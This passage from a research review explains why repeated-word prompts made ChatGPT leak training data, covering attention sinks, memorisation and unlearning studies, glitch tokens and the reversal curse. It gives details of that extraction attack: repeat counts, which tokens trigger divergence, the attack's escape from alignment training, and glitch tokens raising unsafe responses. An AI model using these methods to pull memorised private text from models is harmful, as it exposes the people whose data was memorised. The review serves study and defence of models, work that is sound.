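The account does not explain why LLaMA-3 needs nearly nine times as many repeats as LLaMA-1. The ablation measured the size of internal states, not whether the model kept repeating the word, so it shows that the neurons create the false sinks but does not show whether the false sinks cause the divergence.

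Results from other groups support the part of the explanation about false sinks. Gu and colleagues had already found that when LLaMA or Mistral models read only copies of one token, the share of heads with a first-token sink fell to zero. This agrees with what Yona and colleagues saw, although it looks like the opposite. Every copy has the enlarged state, so the copies split the attention between them and the first one no longer stands out.

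Kiya and colleagues tested the first step of the circuit directly. They took ordinary text and forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself, as a first token must. In Llama 2 7B, the share of heads with a sink on that token rose from under 1% to 84%. It rose to 74% in Llama 3.2 3B, 51% in Qwen2 7B and 47% in Pythia 1B, but only from 4% to 15% in a Mistral model. Making this change in only the first three layers produced at least 90% of the effect, while making it in middle or late layers produced almost none. This is strong evidence that attending only to itself, rather than some other property of the first position, triggers the circuit in most of these models.

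The account also implied that some runs of non-identical tokens would trigger the same circuit. Yona and colleagues confirmed this in LLaMA-2, which gives the account modest support, but they did not measure how often such runs work as an attack.

### A repair inside the model

Switching off the sink neurons altogether would remove the real sink along with the false ones, so Yona and colleagues designed a narrower repair. When the model reads a prompt, the repair records how active the sink neuron is on the second token, which normally has no sink. It then copies that value to every later position, leaving the first token's sink in place, and stops new sinks from forming while the model writes.

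They tested the repaired models on five standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. LLaMA-2's scores changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 points. LLaMA-1 lost 1.83 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and barely changed on the others. Mistral lost between 0.48 and 1.11 points on all five. The researchers call these changes negligible. That seems fair for the LLaMA models, but Mistral's drop on every test suggests that the repair did it slight but real harm. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions, so they are a weak test of long, fluent writing, where sinks are supposed to help.

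Yona and colleagues use examples to show that the repair works. When given the word "company" repeatedly, LLaMA-1 drifted to other text, but after the repair it kept writing "company". This is the best evidence that false sinks cause the divergence, because the intervention changed what the model wrote. The evidence would be stronger with a success rate over many words and prompts.

Unlike OpenAI's filter, the repair acts on the circuit and doesn't depend on recognising a suspicious prompt. It doesn't remove the whole vulnerability, because the instruction's share of the attention in the first layer still shrinks exactly as it did before the repair. Yona and colleagues accept that transformers with this kind of mask remain inherently vulnerable to repeated tokens.

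### From a lost instruction to leaked text

The circuit explains why a model loses track of the instruction to repeat a word, but not why ChatGPT then output private data, which made the failure serious. A model that has lost the instruction still has to write something, but most of what it could write is not a copy of anything. Yona and colleagues list this gap first among their limitations, writing that how a sink leads to leaked training data "remains unclear".

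They do offer an example of possible leakage. When they gave Pythia 12B, an open model trained on the Pile, 50 repeats of the word "as", it produced a short explanation of how 3D printing works. A web page in the training data explains the same steps in different words. The output only paraphrases that page, so it doesn't meet the 50-token standard for memorisation, and many pages about 3D printing must describe slicing a digital model into layers. It is also doubtful that the sink circuit was responsible. Pythia 12B is not among the four models in which Yona and colleagues located sink neurons, and 50 repeats is far below the 450 that even LLaMA-1 needed. Among the five models that Kiya and colleagues tested with repeated tokens, the much smaller Pythia 1B showed the weakest effect.

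Another of their examples shows the usual form of divergence. After a run of "poem", LLaMA-1 wrote that the nineteenth century was a time of great change in the United States, then kept repeating the same few sentences. The 2025 tests of open models likewise produced hardly any recited training data. A false sink alone therefore cannot explain why ChatGPT recited its training data. The most obvious other factors are how much text it had memorized and how readily it produced that text.

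Loss of the chat persona is one plausible link between repetition and the release of memorised text. Nasr and colleagues described their attack as making the model "escape" its alignment training and fall back on plain language modelling. Alignment training takes place almost entirely inside a chat template, which is part of the prefix. If repetition dilutes the whole prefix, the model loses the template as well as the instruction, and could start to behave like a base model. This would fit the evidence that ChatGPT's memorised text was present but hard to reach. No one has tested this explanation by intervening on a chat model's circuit and checking whether the model stops producing memorised text.

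The circuit analysis also doesn't explain why some words extracted far more training data than others. In LLaMA-2, some tokens never produce sinks, including three of the six in "Another one bites the dust". Yona and colleagues conclude that other factors are at work but don't identify them, so even full knowledge of the circuit is not yet enough to predict which words will extract more training data.

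### Whether the same circuit exists in ChatGPT

Researchers found the circuit in models of seven or eight billion parameters, and its details vary even among these. Yona and colleagues report that the first attention layer's mechanism was unique to LLaMA-2. But Peng and colleagues later found a similar two-layer circuit in Llama 3.1 8B and, like Kiya and colleagues, traced it to the unmixed output of a token that can attend only to itself. The principle therefore appears in several models, though the particular heads may be specific to LLaMA-2.

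Mistral is a partial exception. When Peng and colleagues removed the beginning-of-text marker from the input, the sink in Llama 3.1 8B weakened only in the first two layers, but in Mistral 7B v0.3 the share of heads with a sink fell from 87% to 2%. Mistral's sink evidently depends on the marker itself and not on the first position. They attribute this to training in which each token could attend only to a window of recent text, which often excluded the first token. Yona and colleagues had induced sinks by repetition in an earlier Mistral model, so the versions may differ.

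GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, poses a bigger difficulty. It adds a learned vector for each position directly to the token, so the first token's position is marked from the start. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel found that the model's attention sink depends on the first position's vector. Tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. When they replaced that position's vector with the second's, this fell to under 2%. Blanking out the token itself made no difference. They conclude that there is no universal sink mechanism, because other models form sinks without the components that GPT-2 uses.

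Position labels make copies of a word differ, so the convergence theorem does not apply. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared models with different position encodings on runs of "the". LLaMA-2 and Bloom, which encode only relative position, lost their first-token sink, but GPT-2 kept it. Gu and colleagues also found that 62% of heads in GPT2-XL still had a sink on repeated tokens.

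GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, also used learned position vectors. OpenAI has not published the design of gpt-3.5-turbo, but if it kept GPT-3's position encoding, the LLaMA-2 circuit as currently described cannot explain the ChatGPT leak. OPT, an open model from Meta that also adds learned position vectors, diverged in the 2025 tests too, so divergence probably has another cause as well. The circuit explanation is well supported for the LLaMA models but remains a hypothesis for ChatGPT, where the failure became famous.

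### Whether newer designs avoid sinks

Researchers have since asked why training produces sinks and whether a model needs them. Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA-style models with seven billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. In the standard version, 46% of heads had sinks and the largest internal value was 3,818. Adding a rescaling step at the end of each block cut the largest value to 520 and slightly improved predictions, but 45% of heads still had sinks. Sinks can therefore form without the extreme values that the sink neurons produce, so a model might have sinks without this circuit. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that ordinary training produces the extreme values because sinks concentrate the training signal on one token, and a very large state there dampens it.

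Some newer designs provide another way to keep a head's output near zero. Gated attention multiplies the output by a number between zero and one that depends on the current token. Sun and colleagues found that using a separate gate for each head removed sinks and extreme values with little loss in prediction quality. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models add a learned term to the softmax denominator, which absorbs spare attention as an extra token would. Fu and colleagues report that gpt-oss still treats the first position differently on repeated tokens, because this term makes the attention weights differ slightly even between identical tokens.

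Peng and colleagues took the opposite approach and changed training so that the first-token sink forms earlier. Their models beat the standard transformer and roughly matched gated attention. The results so far fit both the view that sinks are a reasonable solution best reached quickly and the view that a better design makes them unnecessary.

Using an architecture other than the transformer does not necessarily remove sinks either. Mamba models process text by updating a running summary and have no attention heads in the usual sense, but *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) describes a comparable concentration on the first token, which grows stronger in deeper layers.

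This research evaluates designs mainly by their sinks, extreme values and prediction quality, not by whether a model keeps repeating a word when told to. If a gated model had no sinks, a repeated word could not act like a sink. But the model's attention would still average over the whole run of repeated words, so a long enough run could outweigh the instruction.

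## What is known about how models store and release memorised text

A model can leak training data only if it has stored the text and something causes it to reproduce that text instead of generating new text. Researchers know a good deal about how models store text, but much less about what triggers them to reproduce it.

### Which texts a model memorises

Duplicates in the training data greatly increase how much text a model memorises, and this effect is well documented. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on the same data without duplicates. Doubling the number of copies of a text more than doubles how often a model reproduces it. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the copies needn't be exact, because a model can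 piece a passage together from several texts that partly overlap.

Training for many epochs has a similar effect, and Nasr and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT this way. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that, beyond some number of repetitions, models tend to memorise their data and do worse on new text. For one model, the benefit of repeating mathematical text levelled off at about ten epochs.

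Larger models memorise more. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) gave 20 open models from six families 32 tokens of their own training data and checked whether they produced the next 32. Within a family, the share of passages recited rose steadily with model size. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) found a similar pattern when fine-tuning Qwen models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The share memorised grew as $N^{0.39}$ to $N^{0.83}$, depending on the dataset, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large would memorise about 2.5 to 7 times as much.

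Across model families, however, size is a poor predictor of how much a model memorises. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, reproduced nearly 10% of the passages that Chen and colleagues sampled, up to 100 times the rate of the first OLMo models. The kind of text probably explains part of that gap, since about three quarters of what the Pythia models memorised was code, formulas or other strictly structured text.

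A developer could use these patterns to estimate roughly how much text a planned model will memorise and what kind, but not which passages. Chen and colleagues found that models had memorised some rare passages but not some common ones, and concluded that memorisation is partly random.

Attempts to predict which passages a model will memorise have had mixed results. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether such predictions could be made from a partly trained model. The finished model could usually reproduce the passages that the partly trained model had memorised, but it could also reproduce many that the partly trained model had not.

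Borkar and colleagues had more success predicting which passages a model will memorise during fine-tuning. They trained a classifier on data from one earlier fine-tuning run, using measurements such as how well the base model already predicts a passage and how much a single training step on that passage improves the prediction. Given one passage that the model will memorise and one that it won't, the classifier ranks them correctly at least 90% of the time in most tests. On web pages, the top 1% of its ranking contained over 90% of the passages that the models went on to memorise. But memorisation was so rare there that even in the top 0.1%, only about 6% of the passages were memorised. On chatbot conversations, the top 1% contained less than a tenth of the memorised passages.

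All these forecasts concern discoverable memorisation, where the tester supplies the opening of the passage. Nobody can use them to predict which passage will follow repetitions of the word "poem", or how many repetitions will come before it.

### Uncertainty before a recitation

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a sign in a model's output probabilities that a recitation was about to begin. They gave LLaMA-2 70B 500 prompts telling it to repeat a token, and it diverged in 78% of cases. At each position $t$ they measured the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model is unsure what comes next:

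$$H_t = -\sum_{u} p_{t,u} \log_2 p_{t,u}$$

Here $p_{t,u}$ is the probability the model gives token $u$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If one token has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits, and a hundred give 6.64.

Before the model recited memorised text, its uncertainty, measured as entropy, rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens. The rise was usually smaller or shorter when the model kept repeating or diverged into largely meaningless text. Ko and colleagues therefore call sustained uncertainty necessary but not sufficient for this kind of leak.

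The evidence that a spike in entropy is necessary for recitation is thin. Repetition produced an exact 50-token match in only one of the 500 outputs (0.2%). The averages Ko and colleagues report come from other kinds of prompt. After prompts of random tokens, mean entropy was 6.64 bits just before memorised text, against 6.10 bits in outputs that contained none. For fine-tuned models prompted with snippets of Wikipedia, the figures were 7.21 and 3.81 bits. These comparisons are uneven because the higher figures cover the five tokens before a recitation, wherever it occurred, while the lower ones cover the first five tokens of an output. Even a fair comparison of averages could show only that spikes are common before recitations, not that they are necessary.

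A model doesn't have to be uncertain to release memorised text. Given the first half of a memorised passage, it often predicts the rest with high confidence. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) found that the gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens in Pythia 2.8B averaged 8.79 on memorised passages and 2.01 on others. Uncertainty could therefore be necessary only when the prompt doesn't already point to a particular passage.

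The spike may also arise simply because the first words of a new document are hard to predict. A model that has lost its instruction and is starting afresh should be uncertain about its next word, whether or not it then recites anything. This would fit the circuit that makes a repeated token look like the start of a text, and a result in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), where models recalled repeated excerpts much better from the beginning than from a random point inside. With probability spread over many words, a slight preference could lead the model to begin a memorised text. Researchers have not tested this by changing the entropy inside a model and observing what it recites.

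### Recall and good guesses

A model can also reproduce training text without having memorised it. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of a document that reads "The murder was committed by John Doe". A model may complete the sentence correctly just because John Doe is a common placeholder name. They use Bayes' rule to separate the two cases. For an opening $p$ and a continuation $s$,

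$$P(s \mid p) = P(s) \cdot \frac{P(p \mid s)}{P(p)}$$

The left side can be large because $s$ is common everywhere, which makes $P(s)$ large, or because $s$ is tied to this opening, which makes the fraction large. Only a large fraction is evidence of recall. The fraction equals $P(s \mid p)/P(s)$, and a tester can estimate $P(s)$ by averaging the probability of $s$ after thousands of unrelated openings. If a name has a probability of 0.3 after its own opening and 0.1 after random ones, the ratio is 3, and the name was probably a guess. If its probability after random openings is 0.0001, the ratio is 3,000. In the study's examples, a sentence ending in "Saginaw Bay" scored 2.9 and a line ending in "South Atlantic Sea Zone" scored 4,052.

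Counterfactual memorisation is a more direct test that compares models trained with and without the passage. It requires retraining for each passage, so Tiwari and colleagues used it only to check their ratio on 50 passages with a small GPT-2 model. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71.

They then applied the ratio to LLaMA and OPT models. Between 55% and 90% of the passages that an ordinary test would label memorised were statistically common, with the highest figure for four-token names. About 40% were common even in a set of passages that each occurred only once in the training data. These percentages depend on the cut-off the researchers chose for the ratio. They also counted a four-token name as "memorised" if the model gave it a probability of 1%, and a 50-token passage at 0.01%, which is far looser than the exact output that Nasr and colleagues required. The result is a reason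 to be wary of memorisation claims about short strings and common phrases, but it casts little doubt on the bitcoin address that ChatGPT released.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, looked for the same distinction inside the model. They took 64-token passages that Pythia models of 2.8 to 12 billion parameters could complete from the first half, and trained small image-recognition networks to sort the passages by the models' attention patterns. An older four-class scheme, which put rare memorised passages in their own class, matched the patterns poorly, and its worst class scored 64.7 out of 100. A three-class scheme separated text the model hadn't memorised, text it could largely infer from the opening, and text it recalled. Every class in this scheme scored at least 89.0. The new scheme still did clearly better after the researchers adjusted for three classes being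 easier to sort than four.

Models relied mainly on attention in the lower layers to produce guessed passages, and on links between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers to produce recalled ones. Researchers who mix the two kinds may therefore be averaging over two mechanisms.

### Starting a recitation and keeping it going

Studies that trace recitation through a model's components nearly always prompt the model with the opening of a memorised passage. They therefore examine recitation from a strong cue, which the ChatGPT attack did not supply.

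Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, asked whether starting a recitation and continuing one use the same components. They studied GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, and found 4,047 Wikipedia passages that it could recite perfectly. They shortened each prompt until the recitation failed, to find the token at which the model switched between reciting and writing something new. For example, one memorised passage describes a man as "a Polish weightlifter" and then ends the sentence. The model keeps reciting if the next token is a full stop, but writes something new if it is "who".

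The researchers compared pairs of prompts on either side of such a point and searched for the smallest set of connections that accounted for the difference. Starting a recitation took 141 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and continuing one took only 14. The smaller circuit could not start a recitation, but the larger one also controlled continuation. When the researchers replaced the larger circuit's activations with those from prompts that had left the memorised path, the model's rate of choosing the memorised token fell from 97% to 12%. The same swap also reduced recitation of other kinds of text, cutting the rate from 77.6% to 9.3% on computer code.

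The evidence for these circuits is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The circuits worked when Lasy and colleagues replaced activations with values from carefully matched prompts, but not when they used zeros or averages, so part of the result may come from the choice of prompts. They were also sceptical of a circuit with only 14 connections, and a much larger model may work differently. They tentatively conclude that a compact trigger controls when the model recites, while the text itself is spread through the model.

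### How stored text survives training

In *Don't Forget!*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) traced memorisation back to the training process. They chose 128 passages for each Pythia model. Half were memorised and half were not, and each half was split equally between passages that appeared more than five times in the training data and passages that appeared five times or fewer. In Pythia 1B, the two memorised groups separated from the two unmemorised groups in under 1% of the training run.

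The researchers then estimated how individual training updates affected each passage. The measure of success in training is the loss, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. Let $g$ be the change in the weights that would lower the loss on a passage fastest, scaled by how steeply the loss falls, let $u$ be the change that an update actually makes, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. The effect of the update is then

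$$\text{change in loss} = -\|g\|\,\|u\|\cos\theta$$

A positive cosine means that the update helps the model predict the passage, and a negative one means that the update makes the model forget it. When the update came from training on the passage itself, the average cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorised passages, about 0.25 for rare memorised ones, and about 0.18 for passages the model never memorised.

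Updates from the rest of the training data had a negative cosine for the frequent passages. Other text kept partly overwriting these passages, which would explain why they needed so many repeats. The cosine was near zero for the rare memorised passages, so one or two exposures could last. It was also near zero for the unmemorised passages, so a lack of interference can't be enough by itself for memorisation. The rare memorised passages also gained more from their own updates.

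This account has some predictive success. Less than a tenth of the way through training, a simple classifier that combined these measurements with the current loss predicted with 90.6% accuracy which passages Pythia 1B would memorise, compared with 84.4% for the loss alone. Half the passages in the sample were memorised, which makes the task much easier than searching a real training set, and the measurements take too much computation to use on a set that large. Eichin and colleagues also had to simulate the updates, because the published models don't include everything needed to replay the originals.

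When the researchers ran Pythia on their own computers, it failed to reproduce between 10% and 20% of the passages on a published list of text it recites. They attribute this to tiny numerical differences that changed occasional tokens. An all-or-nothing test of memorisation can evidently give different results on different hardware.

### Whether memorised text has a location

Researchers disagree about whether they can locate the parts of a model that hold a memorised text. Some of the best evidence that they can comes from ablation. Eichin and colleagues set to zero the parameters that had done most to lower the loss on a set of memorised passages. Zeroing well under 0.1% of the parameters stopped Pythia 1B from reciting any of the passages, with little effect on its predictions of other text. In models of up to a billion parameters, switching off a single attention head was enough. However,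 they chose the parameters using the same passages they tested, so it is unclear how many other memorised texts the ablation would affect.

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how models change during training, cites evidence that a memorised passage is not stored in its own separate set of weights. In experiments from 2024, researchers moved activations between models that had and had not seen a passage. More than half of the interventions that produced memorised tokens used only components involved in general language ability. A model may therefore recite a passage partly by predicting ordinary English.

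The head-pruning study by Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also supports the distributed view. They switched off the 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads that it didn't need for predicting a set of Wikipedia articles. The number of 32-token passages it could recite fell from 5,540 to 473, while its predictions on the articles improved slightly. Removing a different set of heads, chosen with another benchmark, still cut the count to 1,133. Removing 729 heads at random also suppressed recitation, but it ruined the model's ordinary predictions. The paper reports identical random-removal counts for two different numbers of heads in GPT-2-XL, so at least one set of counts is probably wrong, but the main comparison doesn't depend on them.

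Some of this disagreement may come from studying different things. Dentan and colleagues suggest that work pointing to the lower layers had mostly detected guessed text, while work pointing to the upper layers had detected recalled text. An ablation also can't distinguish where a model stores a text from where the text must pass through to be output. A single head could therefore be essential to recitation without storing any of the words. That would reconcile the ablations with the evidence for distributed storage, and it matches the trigger that Lasy and colleagues propose, but it remains a hypothesis.

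A map of memorisation in one model does not fully apply to others. Chen and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time and found that a small group mattered for reproducing most kinds of memorised text. Those heads were in similar layers within a model family, but the layers differed between families.

### What this means for removing it

If a memory had its own components, a developer could delete them with little effect on the rest of the model. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, came close to doing this in OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters, and their results show where the approach stops working. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Moving the weights a small distance $\delta$ in a direction with curvature $c$ raises the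 loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}c\,\delta^2$.

For a single memorised passage, some directions are very sharply curved, because a small change along them spoils the exact wording. But these directions differ from passage to passage, so the directions used for recitation are flat when curvature is averaged over a lot of text. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage and zero for 999 others. Its average curvature is only 0.1, while a direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of 5 for every passage.

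Merullo and colleagues removed the flattest directions from three feed-forward blocks of the larger model. The share of memorised training passages that the model recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, which they had not used to tune the method, the share fell to 16.1%, compared with 60.0% under a rival method that learns from examples of text to forget.

The edit also damaged other abilities. The model kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on recalling facts and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem it reasoned exactly as before and reached the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic and factual knowledge apparently share weight directions with recitation, so removing those directions to stop recitation harms them too.

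Disabling a trigger instead might do less damage to the model's other abilities, and Lasy and colleagues recommend it as the more promising safeguard. But the text would remain in the model, where it might be extracted another way. The attack on ChatGPT showed that fine-tuning can make text easy to extract again after alignment training has made it hard. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased anything, and they expect that further training could bring memorised text back after their edit too.

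Tiwari and colleagues point out that unlearning will largely fail when a model outputs a phrase because the phrase is common. Such text is guessed, so there is nothing specific to remove. Even if a developer deleted every trace of the sentence about the murder, the model would still be likely to name John Doe.

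## Three other failures and how each came to be explained

Nobody set out to find the ChatGPT leak, and researchers have explained only parts of it. Three other failures have fuller histories. Some tokens make models give absurd answers. Models often can't recall a fact in the reverse of the order they learned it. And training on one narrow kind of bad example can make a model misbehave more broadly. For each failure, the main questions are how researchers found it, what kind of explanation they reached, how they tested that explanation, and whether it predicted new instances.

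### Glitch tokens

In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were investigating whether language models place tokens with related meanings close together. They were not looking for failures. A model represents each token by a fixed vector, called its embedding, before the first layer. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes how they sorted the embeddings of a 50,257-token vocabulary into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. Whatever the cluster was about, the same few strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

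A web search turned up little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT. When told to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and it repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". One of OpenAI's GPT-3 models spelled out unrelated words, replied that it couldn't hear, or insulted the user. Rumbelow and Watkins then ran the whole vocabulary through the GPT-3 model and gave the few thousand suspicious tokens to ChatGPT, which failed to repeat 374 of them. They judged 241 of these "merely confused". Many were word fragments such as "ignty", which ChatGPT turned into "sovereignty". The other 133 produced the strange behaviour.

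They offered a training cause as "a possible, partial explanation". OpenAI had built the vocabulary from a large sample of web text, giving frequent strings their own tokens, and had then trained the models on more carefully selected text. If the selection removed nearly every page containing a string, the model had a token for it but almost no examples of its use. Commenters on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards one post at a time. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of bare numbers, so their usernames would have been common in raw Reddit data, and their posts were obvious candidates for removal.

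The strange tokens had stood out because their embeddings lay close to the average of the whole vocabulary, but this clue did not lead to a general test. In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins report that the strange tokens were close to the average in GPT-2 small and in GPT-J, another open model, but tended to be among the farthest from it in GPT-2 XL.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked instead for a sign that follows from the training cause. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A token that appears in the text also gets corrections that counteract the shrinking, but a token that never appears gets none. With a constant learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the length of its embedding $e$ after $t$ steps is

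$$\|e_t\| = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,\|e_0\|$$

If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.00001, the embedding shrinks to about 37% of its original length in 100,000 steps. A short embedding is therefore a sign that the model never learned the token.

This works only if a model has separate matrices for reading tokens and for scoring them as output. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both. Training keeps lowering the score of a token that never comes next, so the token's vector changes a lot even though the model never reads it. For models with a single matrix, Land and Bartolo measured how closely each token's vector resembled those of tokens known to be unused.

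They then took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and prompted the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. Depending on the model, they confirmed about 5% to 50% of the suspects, or 0.1% to 1% of the whole vocabulary. Many of the suspects were therefore false alarms, but the indicator had cut tens of thousands of tokens to a short list before anyone had seen the model fail. Because they prompted only the suspects, these figures don't show how many bad tokens the indicator missed.

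The method needs a model's weights, which companies usually keep secret, but researchers can instead search an open-weight model that shares the closed model's vocabulary. OpenAI has used the same vocabulary in all its models from GPT-4o to GPT-5, including the open-weight gpt-oss. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, searched the gpt-oss embeddings for odd tokens and tried them on GPT-5. When told to repeat an Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word for "people".

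Finke's search also showed that a length test that looks only for short embeddings would miss many of the tokens GPT-5 failed to recognise. Many of these tokens, such as Chinese advertising phrases for lotteries and pornography, had unusually long embeddings, and Finke could not say why. The roughly 936 very short embeddings belonged to reserved tokens and raw bytes.

### Repairing glitch tokens

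By 14 February 2023, ChatGPT no longer failed on the original tokens, but the mismatch between vocabulary and training text returned in later models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten open models by asking each model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. Between 12% and 20% of tokens failed at least one task. These rates are far above those Land and Bartolo found because the test is much harder. A model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters.

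Tang and colleagues also cite reports of glitch tokens in the newest commercial models, but at least one of these may have a different cause. Hruss (*Opus 5 Glitch Text*, 2026) found that the message "see the below", followed by a dash, made Claude Opus 5 write strange text. Hruss suspects that the model was continuing an incomplete prompt as a base model would, which could happen without a faulty token.

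Trying to repair glitch tokens tests the explanation. If they fail because the model never learned their embeddings, spelling the same strings with well-learned tokens should help. The obvious way to do this is to delete the rule that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, uses to build the bad token. In two models, this repaired 37% and 41% of glitch tokens but broke 10% and 6% of normal ones, so the overall failure rate rose. Deleting a rule can break normal tokens because the tokenizer builds long tokens from shorter ones. After Tang and colleagues deleted the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer could no longer form "Infrastructure".

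They then left the tokenizer unchanged and, after tokenization, replaced each glitch token with normal tokens that spelled the same string. This repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average and broke no normal ones. Editing the embeddings instead repaired 58%, and correcting activations in the middle of the network repaired 25%. According to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers who devised the activation method had found that glitch tokens disturb attention patterns and middle-layer activity. The difference in repair rates suggests that these disturbances mostly result from a bad input.

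This is not a clean test, though, because Tang and colleagues tried several replacements for each token and kept the one that worked best. When they just split each glitch token into its two parts, they repaired only 38% to 44% of them. Part of the 85% therefore comes from the search, and many tokens that fail their broad test probably never lacked training.

The repair also reduced the rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests containing glitch tokens from 23.4% to 6.1%.

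### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not learn to answer questions that give B and ask for A. Two researchers had noticed this failure while working on an earlier paper on a different topic.

To control what the models knew, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people. In 30 of the facts the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and each was given in 30 different wordings. In another 30 the description came first. When asked to name the person who fit a description, the largest model was right 96.7% of the time for facts it had seen with the description first, but never for facts it had seen with the name first. For those, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the list.

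The researchers tried to remove the failure by varying the model size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, enlarging the dataset, and adding other facts in both orders so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. None of this helped. Models could easily reverse a fact when the prompt contained it, so the failure lies in what they learn from training text, not in an inability to treat the two sentences as equivalent.

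A second experiment used real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded on only 33% of those pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data, and because GPT-4's training may have made it less likely to answer questions about private individuals. The base models in Meta's first Llama family, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

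Roger Grosse and colleagues found the same asymmetry with a different method in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how much its output would change if one training example were added or removed. As Berglund and colleagues describe the results, examples that mentioned A before B had far more influence on the model's output for a prompt in that order than examples that mentioned B first. The estimates rely on several approximations and the models were private, but the results cover pretraining, which the experiments with invented people did not.

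There were also earlier hints of the failure in research on models' internals. Researchers who rewrote individual facts in a model's weights found that the change worked in only one direction, and others had described feed-forward layers as storing facts as directed links. Berglund and colleagues treat this work as circumstantial evidence, since it was consistent with the failure but had not led anyone to predict it.

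### Why learning one direction need not teach the other

Berglund and colleagues only sketched a cause. They called each training update "myopic" because it improves the prediction of B from A, regardless of whether the model will later need to predict A from B. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) formulated a similar idea mathematically.

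Their simplest case is a model that reads one token and predicts the next from a table of scores $\Theta$. Row $i$ holds the scores of all possible next tokens when the input is token $i$, and a softmax turns those scores into the probability $P(j \mid i)$ of each next token $j$.

Suppose the vocabulary is "Marta", "mayor", "Oskar" and "baker", and every score starts at zero, so every prediction has a probability of 25%. The model now trains on "Marta" followed by "mayor". One training step changes the scores in the "Marta" row by

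$$\Delta\Theta_{ij} = \eta\,\big(\mathbb{1}[j \text{ is correct}] - P(j \mid i)\big)$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 for "mayor" and 0 for the rest. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 4, the score of "mayor" rises by $4 \times 0.75 = 3$ and the other three scores fall by $4 \times 0.25 = 1$. The probability of "mayor" after "Marta" goes from 25% to about 95%. But the model didn't use the "mayor" row to make this prediction, so the step leaves that row at zero. The probability of "Marta" after "mayor" is still 25%.

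A real model doesn't have a separate row for each token, because its tokens share weights. Zhu and colleagues therefore also analysed tokens represented by random vectors that overlap slightly. If $L$ is the training loss and $L^{\text{rev}}$ is the loss on a fact the model has seen only in the other direction, then

$$\frac{L^{\text{rev}}(t)}{L^{\text{rev}}(0)} \ge \left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

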